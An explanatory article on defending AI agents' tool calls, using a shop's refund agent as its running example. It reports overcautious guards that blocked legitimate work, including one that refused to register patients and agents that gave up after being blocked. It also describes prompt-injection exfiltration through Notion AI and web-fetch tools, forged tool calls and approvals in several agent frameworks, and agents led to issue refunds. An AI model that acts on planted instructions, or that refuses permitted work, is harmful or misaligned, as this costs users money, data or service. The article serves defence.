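A blocking check protects only the paths on which it runs. Suppose the shop splits its assistant into a reception agent, which greets customers, and a refund agent, to which the reception agent passes refund requests. The Agents SDK, which calls this transfer a handoff, runs input checks only for the first agent in the chain, so an input check on the refund agent doesn't run when Ana's request arrives by handoff. Output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer, so an output check on the reception agent doesn't run either, and Ana's refund goes through without passing either check.

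Tool checks are better placed, since the kit runs them before and after every call to the tool they are attached to. But they cover only function tools, those whose code the developer wrote. They don't cover tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files, and several of these can do more damage than a refund. OpenAI adds that the checks don't cover handoffs, and that an agent packaged as a tool has no direct setting for them.

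OpenAI recommends another mechanism, the approval pause, for shell commands, edits and cancellations. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the kit records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the saved state of the run. A person or a policy in ordinary code approves or rejects the call, and the application then resumes the same run, days later if necessary. The pause also works for tools deep inside a chain of agents. The application separately needs a way to verify that an approval is genuine.

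OpenAI's remedy for these gaps, "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect", is also the simplest way to achieve complete mediation. If customers can contact the company by chat, email or telephone, and either of two agents can issue refunds, there are six routes to the payment. A third agent adds three more. A check inside the payment function covers all nine with no extra work.

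AWS similarly recommends that systems with several agents have a checkpoint wherever data enters or leaves an agent, because guardrails around each model don't inspect the data that agents exchange through tools.

Earlier checks are still useful for rejecting abusive messages before the shop spends money on them. They may also have access to information that a check beside the tool lacks. For example, the arguments "order 4417, €60" don't show whether Ana asked for the refund or a planted instruction triggered it. The application has to pass that context along, and OpenAI advises giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

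### Saving and displaying are effects too

Developers readily see that a payment is an effect, but they may not treat a saved edit as one, because the user can undo it.

*Notion AI*, a January 2026 report by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack on the document editor Notion in which the check came too late. A user uploaded a CV containing hidden instructions and asked Notion's assistant to update a hiring document. The assistant followed the instructions and inserted an image whose web address contained text from the document. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, and the browser had already requested the image from the attacker's server. That request included the text, so the data leaked even if the user refused.

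If Notion had saved the edit without loading the image, the document would have contained an unwanted link, but no data would have leaked. PromptArmor therefore recommended that Notion stop loading external images in the assistant's output without approval, and set a strict Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which servers a page may contact. Both measures work even if the application saves an edit too early.

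PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and received the reply "Not Applicable" five days later. It made the problem public on 7 January 2026, and Notion deployed a fix for document edits that night. PromptArmor later explained that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion. The announcement of the fix doesn't specify whether Notion now delays the save, the image or both, and it doesn't mention email drafts, in which PromptArmor had found a similar leak.

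Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a similar fault at an even earlier stage. When a user opens a project folder, the program asks whether to trust it. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), entry CVE-2025-59536 in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, records that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user accepted. It rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10. The attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is the situation the dialog is meant to guard against. Version 1.0.111 fixed the fault, and most users received it through automatic updates.

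In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe such faults, which they and their colleagues at the security company Check Point found in how Claude Code handled a project's settings. These settings could define commands that run automatically, connect the agent to outside tools, or change values that Claude Code uses at startup. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* links CVE-2025-59536 to the outside tools, where settings in a folder still awaiting the user's approval could override the safeguard that asked for that approval.

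A related fault, CVE-2026-21852, needed only a network request. Check Point reports that a project could redirect Claude Code's authenticated traffic before the user gave consent, which exposed the API key, the secret that identifies the user's account. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists the fault's severity as 5.3. Donenfeld and Vanunu's team worked with Anthropic on the fixes. To prevent all faults of this kind, a program has to ask for the user's consent before it acts on anything in the project folder, including settings.

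### Staged execution

Checking every small step before it runs can make an agent slow, and each check covers only one step. With staged execution, the agent continues with work that the application can reverse, while the application holds external actions as drafts and releases them only after a check has approved the whole result.

For Ana's kettle, the assistant might add "arrived cracked" to the notes in a working copy of the order, and draft the €60 refund and a confirmation email. The check then examines all three together. It might detect that the email gives the refund as €80 instead of €60, an error that a check on either one alone could miss. If the check allows the set, the application commits it by making the note permanent and sending the refund and the email. Otherwise, the application discards all three, leaving Ana's order unchanged.

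*Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, releases outward effects only after a validation step has produced one decision for the whole task. The validation step bases this decision on where each piece of data came from, what the agent has authority to do, which outward effects are waiting, and what constraints apply to the task.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) adds a fallback for effects that have already happened. If a task doesn't meet its conditions, the system rolls back its changes or compensates for them. Rolling back restores the earlier data, while compensating offsets the old action with a new one, such as charging Ana's card after a mistaken refund. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a language model write a compensating action for each step in advance, then runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of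 everything its agents have done, and a separate undo agent can reverse those actions depending on a measure of severity.

*POLAR* objects that people can audit the rollback in these systems only after execution. It also cites a definition from automated planning research, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. The shop can restore an order note exactly, but it may not be able to recover a refund, and it cannot unsend an email. The shop should therefore work out how to reverse each tool's effects before giving the agent that tool, and stage any effect it doesn't know how to reverse.

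Some work is hard to stage. If the payment provider issues a reference number only after it has paid, the assistant can't finish an email that quotes the number while the refund is still a draft. Several outward effects also can't happen at the same moment, so the refund may succeed and the email then fail. A draft can also go out of date, for instance if a member of staff refunds the same order while the draft is waiting, so the application has to check the facts again when it commits.

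The most awkward limit is that some actions look internal but send data outside the system. Reading a web page sends its address to someone else's server, and the address can carry data. Willison (2026) reported in July that researchers had extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it had fetched. In September 2025, Willison described a similar leak through Notion's search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms. He suggested removing its ability to accept addresses as a short-term fix.

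Drafts and private messages can leak in the same way. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email a user's own inbox without approval, which is sensible if the inbox counts as internal, but Willison recounts that the messages could load outside images when displayed and so send data to an attacker. An application therefore has to sort its tools by whether they let anything leave its own systems, which the labels "read" and "write" don't show. A lookup in the shop's database can proceed during staging once the application has confirmed that the customer may see the record, but a web request has to wait for a verdict or stay within a fixed list of addresses.

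### How accurate are checks on tool calls?

A check that finishes in time can still be wrong. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge a tool call before it runs.

The researchers began with records of agents solving multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Five models produced the records, and the researchers kept only those without errors. A program then altered a step in a copy of each record to introduce one of 12 faults, such as a planted instruction, a leaked password, an invented tool or a misleading tool description, and cut the record off there. The guard received the user's request, the list of tools and the steps so far, and had to judge the record before the unsafe call could reach a real system. Because the program had made each alteration, the researchers knew the right answer without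 using another model to label the records.

The benchmark has more than 1,000 records, about 90 for each fault. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models and 7 specialised guardrails, sometimes asking them only whether a record was safe and sometimes to choose among risk categories. The table shows four results from across the range. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, so a guard that blocks everything, or nothing, scores 50%.

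| Guard | Question | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B (specialised) | Safe or unsafe? | 14% | 1% | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (general) | Safe or unsafe? | 99% | 100% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | Safe or unsafe, with definitions of the risks? | 69% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | Harmless, or which of four kinds of risk? | 83% | 16% | 84% |

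Several specialised guardrails missed most of the faults, while many general models flagged nearly everything. Offering a choice of categories helped Qwen3-14B greatly but didn't help every model. GPT-5 mini caught 64% of unsafe records with definitions and a yes-or-no question, but only 16% when it had to choose among the categories.

Qwen3-14B's average also combines very different detection rates for different faults. The model caught every planted instruction in a tool's results, but only 58% of those in a tool's description and 48% of internal data leaks.

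Even the best result in the table would mean many false alarms for a shop. If 10 of every 1,000 tool calls were unsafe, a check with Qwen3-14B's rates would stop about 8 of them, along with about 159 of the 990 harmless calls. Staff reviewing every blocked call would find roughly 19 false alarms for each unsafe call.

The general models tested were mostly small or fast ones, so stronger models may do better. The tests also used altered records, which cannot adapt to the guard as a real attacker would. Chen and colleagues found that success on their benchmark correlated strongly with skill at reading structured data (about 0.8) but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). A guardrail's good results on chat messages are therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge tool calls. Longer records were no harder to judge, and accuracy rose for those with 15 or more steps.

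Ordinary code in the dispatch layer can catch several of the 12 faults without a language model. It can reject a tool that isn't on the shop's list, an unexpected argument, or text where the tool requires a number, and it will never confuse these with harmless calls. The model-based check can then be limited to questions of meaning. *ToolSafe* (2026) splits those questions into three steps, judging first whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed call is linked to an attack by a third party, and only then whether the call is safe. That could help with Ana's refund, where the same call may be proper or improper depending on who wanted it.

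Strict rules can stop many more attacks, but they can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that checks tool calls and returns feedback to the agent. Across six domains, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%, and that of indirect attacks from 15.4% to 4.5%. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%, and dropped to zero in travel, finance and legal work. These figures exclude medicine, where the guard had refused to let agents register patients.

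The same guard did much less harm on τ²-bench, a separate test of customer-service agents, where task success fell from 86.9% to 75.0% in retail and from 77.5% to 73.8% in airline tasks. The loss evidently depends on the setting, so a shop would have to measure it on its own refunds. The success rate of attacks that needed no tool call fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%, so an agent with a strict tool check still needs a check on what it writes.

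An agent can continue its task after a call is blocked. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 guardrails, learned from earlier faulty runs, to a coding agent, and three reviewers judged the effect on 300 runs. They found that 129 runs became safer, 100 of them with all the legitimate work preserved, and 32 got worse. In 55 runs the agent left some legitimate work undone, often because it gave up after a guardrail stopped it.

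A tool check in the Agents SDK can either halt the run or return a message to the model. If the assistant requests an €80 refund for Ana's €60 kettle, a message stating the limit lets it correct the amount and finish the job. The corrected call then needs its own check, and the shop should cap the number of attempts, because an assistant under an attacker's influence can use the same messages to search for a call that passes.

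## How can the system tell that an action was really approved?

A check that finishes in time protects Ana's shop only if the dispatch layer runs exactly what the check allowed. Many agent toolkits don't enforce this. Their dispatch layer runs anything formatted like a tool call, without verifying that the model wrote it or that the checks around the model allowed it.

### A tool call is only data

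Strands Agents, AWS's open-source agent toolkit, adds the model's tool call to the conversation history as a block of data with an ID. The toolkit's event loop, which acts as the dispatch layer, reads the newest message, finds the block and runs the tool. The reference page *strands.event_loop.event_loop* lists "Execute tools based on model requests" as one of the loop's tasks.

Nothing in a tool-call block proves that the request came from the model. The conversation history may also include content from the customer's browser, a database of saved conversations, another agent or a person answering a confirmation question. If one of these sources can insert a correctly formatted block in the right place, the event loop may run the tool even though the model never requested it.

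When a run pauses for approval, the model has already written the tool call but the tool has not yet run. Toolkits resume by running the call from the saved history, because asking the model again would waste money and might produce a different call. To do this safely, the application must verify that the saved call and the approval are genuine.

### CoreBreak

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented faults of this kind in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, the company behind AI SDK. They call the pattern CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the model never ran in several attack paths, so system prompts and content filters could not block them. An attacker needed something different for each product. The severity scores below use CVSS 4.0, a standard scale with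 a maximum of 10.

| Product | Entry | What an attacker needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness, before 31 July 2026 | CVE-2026-18830 | A login with permission to call the harness | 8.6 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, before 2.5.0 | CVE-2026-18236 | A way to add events to an agent's session history | 9.3 |
| Vercel's Codex harness, before 1.0.29 | CVE-2026-64650 | Linux, an active session with a tool on the host machine, and hostile code already in the sandbox | 6.3 |
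| Vercel's OpenCode harness, before 1.0.28 | CVE-2026-64651 | The same | 6.3 |

A harness is the ready-made code around a model that keeps the conversation and runs the tools. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a caller could put a tool-call block in the last message of a request to the AgentCore harness, and the event loop could then run the named tool "without model mediation". The caller could reach only the tools the customer had configured. AWS now rejects such blocks before the request reaches the event loop. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

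Google's ADK lets developers mark a sensitive tool so that each call waits for a person's approval. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent running it, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Someone who could add events to the session history could therefore get ADK to run a tool by forging a person's approval.

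Google added the missing checks in ADK 2.5.0. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all earlier versions as affected. The same release fixed a related flaw in ADK's optional mode for resuming interrupted runs, which had accepted tool calls inside user messages. That flaw has no CVE number of its own, so developers who check only the CVE entry will not learn of it.

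Vercel's packages connect an application to coding agents that run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. A relay lets the agent use selected tools on the host machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64651*, the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Hostile code in the sandbox, such as a malicious software dependency, could meet that condition. The repaired relay requires an "exact, short-lived, one-time authorization" that matches a call it has observed the model make. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* records the same repair for the Codex package, although its description mistakenly names the OpenCode package.

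The scores are based on different assumptions about the attacker. Google's 9.3 is for an attacker with no privileges, although an outsider can add events to the history only if the application around ADK provides a way in. AWS's 8.6 is for a caller with low privileges, according to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, and the 6.3 is for an attacker with local access to the machine. AWS, Google and GitHub assigned the scores, and NVD had not added its own assessment to the Google and Vercel entries. For a particular application, the tools its agent can run probably matter more than the score.

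The vendors' records do not show whether anyone exploited these faults before they were repaired. Ingber and Ivgi sent demonstration code to the vendors but did not publish it, which limits misuse and also makes it harder for outsiders to test the repaired versions. The advisories describe what each vendor changed, but they are not independent evidence that the changes work.

### What AWS left unchanged in Strands

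AWS's repair covers its managed service. The researchers say AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands, which developers can also run themselves, and the Strands code for Python has a similar shortcut. The Hacker News confirmed that the shortcut was still in the project's main branch on 5 August 2026, under a comment that begins "Skip model invocation". A change proposed in April would have removed it, but the project closed the proposal unmerged on 19 June.

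AWS changed the documentation instead. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that if the most recent message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool without calling the model, and that whoever wrote the call chooses the tool and its arguments. It tells developers to build the history from their own application's data. If they must accept history from outside, they should remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end.

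Stripping still lets forged tool results through. A forged result that reads "a member of staff has approved this refund" wouldn't run anything directly, but it could lead the model to request the refund.

Ingber and Ivgi report that AWS considers this behaviour the customer's responsibility. That is reasonable for a toolkit, since an application that accepts only plain text from its users isn't exposed. But just above the shortcut, the same file has a narrower route that resumes only from a message the agent itself stored before an interruption. The event loop evidently doesn't have to accept whatever message comes last in order to resume a run.

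Developers can also run agents without the harness, directly on AgentCore Runtime, the underlying AWS service. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that Runtime then offers "no server-side protection" against supplied tool calls, so the customer's code must check that the prompt is plain text and reject or remove any tool calls.

### Forged human confirmations

A person's approval can be just as easy to forge if it returns to the server as an ordinary message. Many chat pages keep the conversation in the browser and send the whole history to the server each turn. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes this as the standard pattern for its chat component and calls the history "client-controlled input".

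Before a repair in June 2026, the server rebuilt approved tool calls from that history and ran them without checking them again, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*. A customer who forged an approval could therefore run a tool call that the model never proposed. Forging the click alone would gain her little if she could have pressed "Approve" herself, but if a member of staff was supposed to decide, she would also bypass that person's decision. Vercel credited the finding to Anthropic's security team and its model Claude.

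The repaired server checks that the arguments match the format the tool expects and applies the approval policy again. This blocks malformed calls and calls to tools that the policy forbids. It can't stop a forged approval for a permitted refund, because the policy requires the user's approval and the forged history already contains it. To prevent this, developers must give the server a secret to sign its approval requests with. This setting is optional and still marked "experimental" in its name.

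### Building an approval record

Suppose Ana also wants €240 back for a coffee machine, order 4502. The amount is above €100, so Marta, who works for the shop, has to approve it. A program that stores only "approved: yes" in the conversation has no record of what Marta approved, and anyone who can write to the conversation can write those words.

An approval record replaces them with an entry in the shop's own database. It identifies the customer's session, the agent, the tool and the exact arguments, and it has an expiry time and a single-use number. It should also name the approver, so that an automatic approval under a rule can't pass for Marta's. The dispatch layer verifies the record immediately before it runs the tool:

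```
When Marta or a rule allows a proposed call:
    save { number: new random number, approver,
           session, agent, tool,
           arguments: canonical(arguments),
           expires: now + 15 minutes, used: no }

Immediately before a tool runs:
    find and lock the record with this number   (none: block)
    block unless record.session   = session of this login
             and record.agent     = agent making the call
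             and record.tool      = call.tool
             and record.arguments = canonical(call.arguments)
             and now < record.expires
             and record.used      = no
    set record.used = yes and save
    run record.tool with record.arguments
```

The server must take the session from the customer's login and the agent's identity from the running program. If it copied either from the tool call, a forger could fill in the right value. The last line runs the action stored in the record, so nothing can alter the arguments between the comparison and the payment.

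If two requests arrive together, the lock makes the later one wait until the first has marked the record as used. Without the lock, both could read the record as unused and pay. The program marks the record as used before it pays. If it crashes between these steps, Ana needs a new approval, but if it paid first, a crash could lead it to pay her twice.

Each field prevents a different failure:

| Field removed | What can go wrong in the shop |
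|---|---|
| Session | An approval to display order 4502 also works in another customer's chat, which then shows Ana's address |
| Agent | An agent that should only sort emails uses an approval meant for the refund agent |
| Tool | An approval to display order 4502 also cancels it, because both tools take only an order number |
| Arguments | An approval for €240 pays €2,400 |
| Expiry | A thief who gets Ana's password next year uses an approval that she never used |
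| Single-use number | The shop pays €240 each time someone presents the same approval |

The checks missing from ADK are those in the agent and arguments rows, plus a check that the call had actually been paused for approval. Vercel's repaired relay checks the tool, the arguments, the expiry and whether the approval has already been used.

Approval records also help when the shop investigates a refund afterwards. trackr.live suggests searching an agent's logs for tool runs with no earlier model call in the same turn. Its sample search checks only the first model call and the first tool run in each trace (the log of one request), so one genuine model call at the start hides any forged tool run that follows. If the shop stores every tool run with its approval number, it can match runs to approvals one by one.

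### Rejecting, matching and signing

Vendors use simpler methods than the full record, and each covers part of the problem.

Rejecting tool calls sent by callers is the easiest defence to build. The server doesn't need to store any state, and callers rarely have a good reason to send a tool call. But every entry point has to reject them, including the one that loads saved conversations. This defence also can't handle Marta's approval, which legitimately comes from outside the model.

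The server can instead check the returned result against the original call it stored. The AgentCore harness does this for inline functions, which run on the caller's side. AWS explains that the harness stores the model's call in the session and accepts only a matching result for that session. A forged result can't resume the function if there is no pending call.

Matching an approval to the original call is reliable only if the record of that call is reliable. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing*, which documents another web toolkit, describes a server that validates identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of data) before it runs anything. But the server reconstructs the calls it expects from the history the browser sends. Unless something else protects that history, an attacker can forge both the history and the approval so that they match. ADK's comparison could in principle have a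 similar weakness if an attacker could add a false original call as well as the confirmation. Google's ban on tool calls in users' messages blocks one way of doing that.

Signing suits applications that keep the conversation in the browser. AI SDK's server signs the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments with an HMAC, a short code derived from that data and a secret key. If anyone changes €240 to €2,400, the code no longer matches, and nobody can compute a new one without the key. The server still refuses a call with a valid signature if the policy now forbids it.

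A signature can't enforce single use, because verifying the same data with the same key always gives the same result. The server has to keep track of which approvals it has used. AI SDK's description of the signature doesn't mention a session or an expiry time either, so a developer who wants the full record would need to add both and keep a list of used numbers.

| Method | Stops an invented call | Stops a second use | Depends on |
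|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Yes, at each entry point that applies it | No | Finding every entry point |
| Match | Yes, if the caller can't write the original | Only if the server marks the original as used | Protected storage |
| Sign | Yes | Only with a list of used numbers | A secret key |

A shop with a database can check an action against its own approval records, and it needs no signature as long as those records stay in the database. Signing becomes useful when an approval has to pass through a browser or another company's system.

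### Where the keys and the state must live

The signing key must be inaccessible to anything whose requests it authenticates, so it cannot be kept in the browser, the model's input or any sandbox where the agent runs code. AI SDK reads its secret from an environment variable, a value the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer asks a support agent to run code that reveals environment variables. Google's design runs the agent's code in a sandbox with no network access.

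For real deployments, Google recommends a key pair whose private key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. A database can then verify signatures with the public key, which can't create them. An HMAC uses the same key for both tasks, so any server that can verify an approval can also forge one.

A hardware module keeps the key from being stolen, but a program that is allowed to request signatures can still request the wrong ones. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to sign its own approvals. In Ana's shop, a separate approval service should sign them, and only after Marta or a fixed rule has allowed the call.

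The records need similar protection. Strands Agents advises developers to keep history in storage that only the application can write to. The sample code in Convex's *Tool Approval* stores each decision under a conversation number and an approval number, then continues the run from the saved decision. The browser therefore needs to send only the two numbers and the person's choice, but the server still has to confirm that the logged-in person is allowed to make that choice.

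Applications that run on several servers must share the signing secret and the list of used numbers between them. AI SDK requires the same secret on every server because one server may sign an approval that another verifies. If four servers each keep a separate list of used numbers, one approval can be used to make the same payment four times.

Changing the key can also invalidate genuine approvals. AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists a changed secret as a cause of rejection, along with forged approvals and altered arguments. The server should therefore keep the old key for verification until the last approval signed with it has expired.

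### A misled model can produce a valid record

The main objection to these checks is that they confirm the model wrote a call but can't show whether the call was a good decision. If a hidden instruction in a returns document causes the model to request a refund, the call will match the stored original and have a valid signature, even though its arguments are what the attacker wanted.

The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reports that researchers at Pillar Security showed how an outsider's text could lead an agent in a Google software project to issue a command from a trusted account. The command passed a gate that checked only who had issued it. Google deleted the workflows. Pillar recommends, among other measures, "an authorization signal that untrusted text cannot generate".

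In Google's refund demonstration, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. Each agent signs its own changes to the database, so if someone later edits a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alarm. But if the agent requests $10,000, its signature is valid. The design therefore includes another layer with fixed rules, which blocks the payment because it exceeds a limit. Help Net Security describes the demonstration but doesn't report a measurement of how many attacks the design stops. A limit on the amount also wouldn't stop an unjustified refund of $149.

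Binding still makes the other checks worth having. In the TraceSafe test, Qwen3-14B caught 83% of unsafe records. If a share *s* of attacks bypasses a check with that detection rate, the check catches only 83% × (1 − *s*) of all attacks. An attacker who knows of a bypass will always use it, so *s* becomes 1 and the check catches nothing. Approval records force the attacker back through the check, where, at that rate, 17% of attacks would still succeed. Making each approval single-use also prevents the attacker from turning one mistaken approval into a hundred payments.

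The shop can gain more by choosing carefully what creates a record. If a request from the model is enough, a misled model can get one. But if Ana has to press "Return this item" on the page for order 4417, and the server creates the record from that click, a planted instruction can't produce it. The model can still request a refund on another order, but the dispatch layer will find no matching record. Ana has to take an extra step, and the shop has to know in advance which actions need a click.

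A person may approve an action based on false information from the model. The record proves that Marta allowed a €240 refund on order 4502, but the model's output may have included a false claim that the coffee machine had already been returned. Her screen should therefore show the tool and arguments from the stored proposal and the return status from the warehouse's system, and keep the model's explanation visibly separate. She may still make the wrong decision, and the dispatch layer will carry it out.

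## What if the thing that was checked changes before it is used?

An approval record ensures that the shop pays the amount Marta approved on the order she approved, but the order itself can still change. After she approves the €240 refund for Ana's coffee machine, a colleague might send Ana a replacement. The refund call would still match the record in every field, so Ana would get both the money and a new machine.

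An order, file, web page or price can be changed from outside the application after the check, and the application can't predict when. The application can also alter the data itself by decoding, expanding, shortening or unmasking it after the check. To catch outside changes, the application needs to compare the current data with the checked version at the moment of use. The application's own changes are easier to deal with, because developers can move them ahead of the check.

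### Agents leave long gaps

An agent leaves a long gap between checking something and using it because the model has to read the result of one tool call before it writes the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent calls in a simulated Slack workspace.

They built their benchmark from AgentDojo, a public collection of 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They removed the tasks designed for prompt injection and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call depends on it being unchanged. Looking up an order and then refunding it would qualify, for example. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were labelled vulnerable. The results below count opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

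Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, all with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A language model rewords the user's request before the agent plans its work, for example by adding an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, though no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.
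- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels each ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a use. A simple program then follows the agent's calls and halts it at a labelled pair. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the poor result to the labels, which rest on tool descriptions alone, whereas the human labelling also took account of the request and the plan.
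- **Tool fusing.** The application combines a labelled pair into one tool that makes both calls without returning to the model in between. The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could be chance. The combination was unlikely to achieve much, because rewriting changed few plans and fusing only worked on pairs the monitor had labelled. The count also doesn't reflect shorter gaps, and shortening gaps is what fusing does best. In the combined test, the average gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

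With a fused tool, the model can no longer read the order before it decides on the refund, so the tool's code has to contain the rule for refusing. Another program can also still change the order during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the database prevents it, even though Lilienthal and Hong call the fused calls atomic.

### Web pages that change while the agent decides

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a July survey of 39 papers, groups *Mind the Gap* with *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of agents that operate a web browser. The newer study tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. The pages changed while the model was deciding what to do, which typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

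All ten agents failed some of the tests, and seven failed all of them. The other three resisted layout changes, such as a subscription box that appears on top of the intended link. They identify a button by its place in the page's structure, while most of the others click on a position on the screen. But every agent failed when only the content changed. For example, the agents were told to buy a ticket for at most $600. They saw a price of $500 and bought the ticket after the price had risen to $700.

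Jiang and colleagues propose having the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. Immediately before the agent acts, the application reads this record and, if it contains a relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. On a sample agent from OpenAI, all 14 cases triggered the fault without this defence and none did with it, over ten runs each. Adding a warning about page changes to the system prompt made no measurable difference.

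The defence adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and the tests didn't measure how often it would interrupt a task when there was no attack. Browsers have no command that checks a page and clicks on it in a single operation. Jiang and colleagues propose adding one that would click only if a stated condition still held, equivalent to a feature databases have had for decades.

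### Copy, compare or combine

Some data only has to stay the same between the check and its use. Suppose Ana sends a link to a photo of her broken coffee machine. If the check downloads the photo and the application later downloads it again for the model, the website can supply a different file the second time. The shop should download the photo once, store a copy that nothing can alter, and give that copy to both the check and the model. Operating systems offer a similar protection for files. A program can open a file once and keep working through that connection, so it still reaches the original file if someone later points the file's name at something else.

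A copy of an order's status doesn't help, because the shop needs the current status. The shop can instead give each order a version number that rises with every change. A refund checked against version 17 goes ahead only if the order is still at version 17. For a file, the shop can compare hashes instead. Web services offer this kind of comparison through the standard If-Match request header.

The program must compare the order's version and write the update in one atomic operation, meaning that no other program can change the order in between. Comparing the version and then writing in a separate step makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it.

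A version number can't distinguish a replacement machine from a note saying that Ana telephoned, since both raise it. The shop can therefore put the actual conditions into the write:

```
update orders
set    status = 'refund pending', refunded = refunded + 240
where  id = 4502
  and  status = 'returned'
  and  paid - refunded >= 240
```

The shop sends the money only if the database reports that it changed one row, since zero rows means the order no longer qualifies. The code that sends replacements needs a similar conditional write, so that whichever request arrives first claims the order and the other fails. The conditional write for refunds would also have stopped Ana's double refund from two browser tabs.

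Another company handles the payment, outside the shop's database, so the shop claims the order before it pays. If the payment provider refuses, the shop restores the order. If the provider's reply gets lost, the shop doesn't know whether the money has left. It can safely repeat the request if both requests use the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice.

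| Change after the check | Separate check, then payment | Version in the write | Conditions in the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague sends a replacement | Ana gets both | Refund blocked | Refund blocked |
| A colleague adds a note | Refund sent | Refund blocked needlessly | Refund sent |
| Ana's bank reverses the charge, which the shop records in another table | Ana gets €480 | Ana gets €480 | Ana gets €480 |

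### How well conditional writes work

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The researchers wrote 16 operations of the kind that agents perform on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In the main test, a second program changed the data between the check and the write whenever the method allowed a change at that point. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

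| Method | Unsafe writes | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Version in the write | 0% | 38.1% |
| Conditions in the write | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the row, check, write | 0% | 89.8% |

Under this timing, a separate check was no better than none. But when Zheng and colleagues changed the data at random moments, at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check ended in an unsafe write. A developer who tests under ordinary load would probably never see the fault, but an attacker who can choose when to change the data could produce it much more often.

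Locking gave the highest completion rate because the competing change had to wait until the agent's operation finished. But a shop can't hold a lock for the minutes Marta takes to decide, so it should take the lock only for the final check and write. Speed hardly matters, since every method had a median time under a millisecond.

Version checks failed in 4.9% of cases when the application took the expected version from the model's tool call. Models sometimes copied the number wrongly, and Phi-4-mini, a small open model, did so in 43.7% of its proposals. If the wrong number matched the order's new version, the write went through. There were no unsafe writes when the application recorded the version itself as it read the data, so the model should not handle version numbers.

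Conditions protect only against the hazards they cover. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. The version check stopped three but missed the two in which the relevant fact was in another table, as the bank's reversal was in Ana's case.

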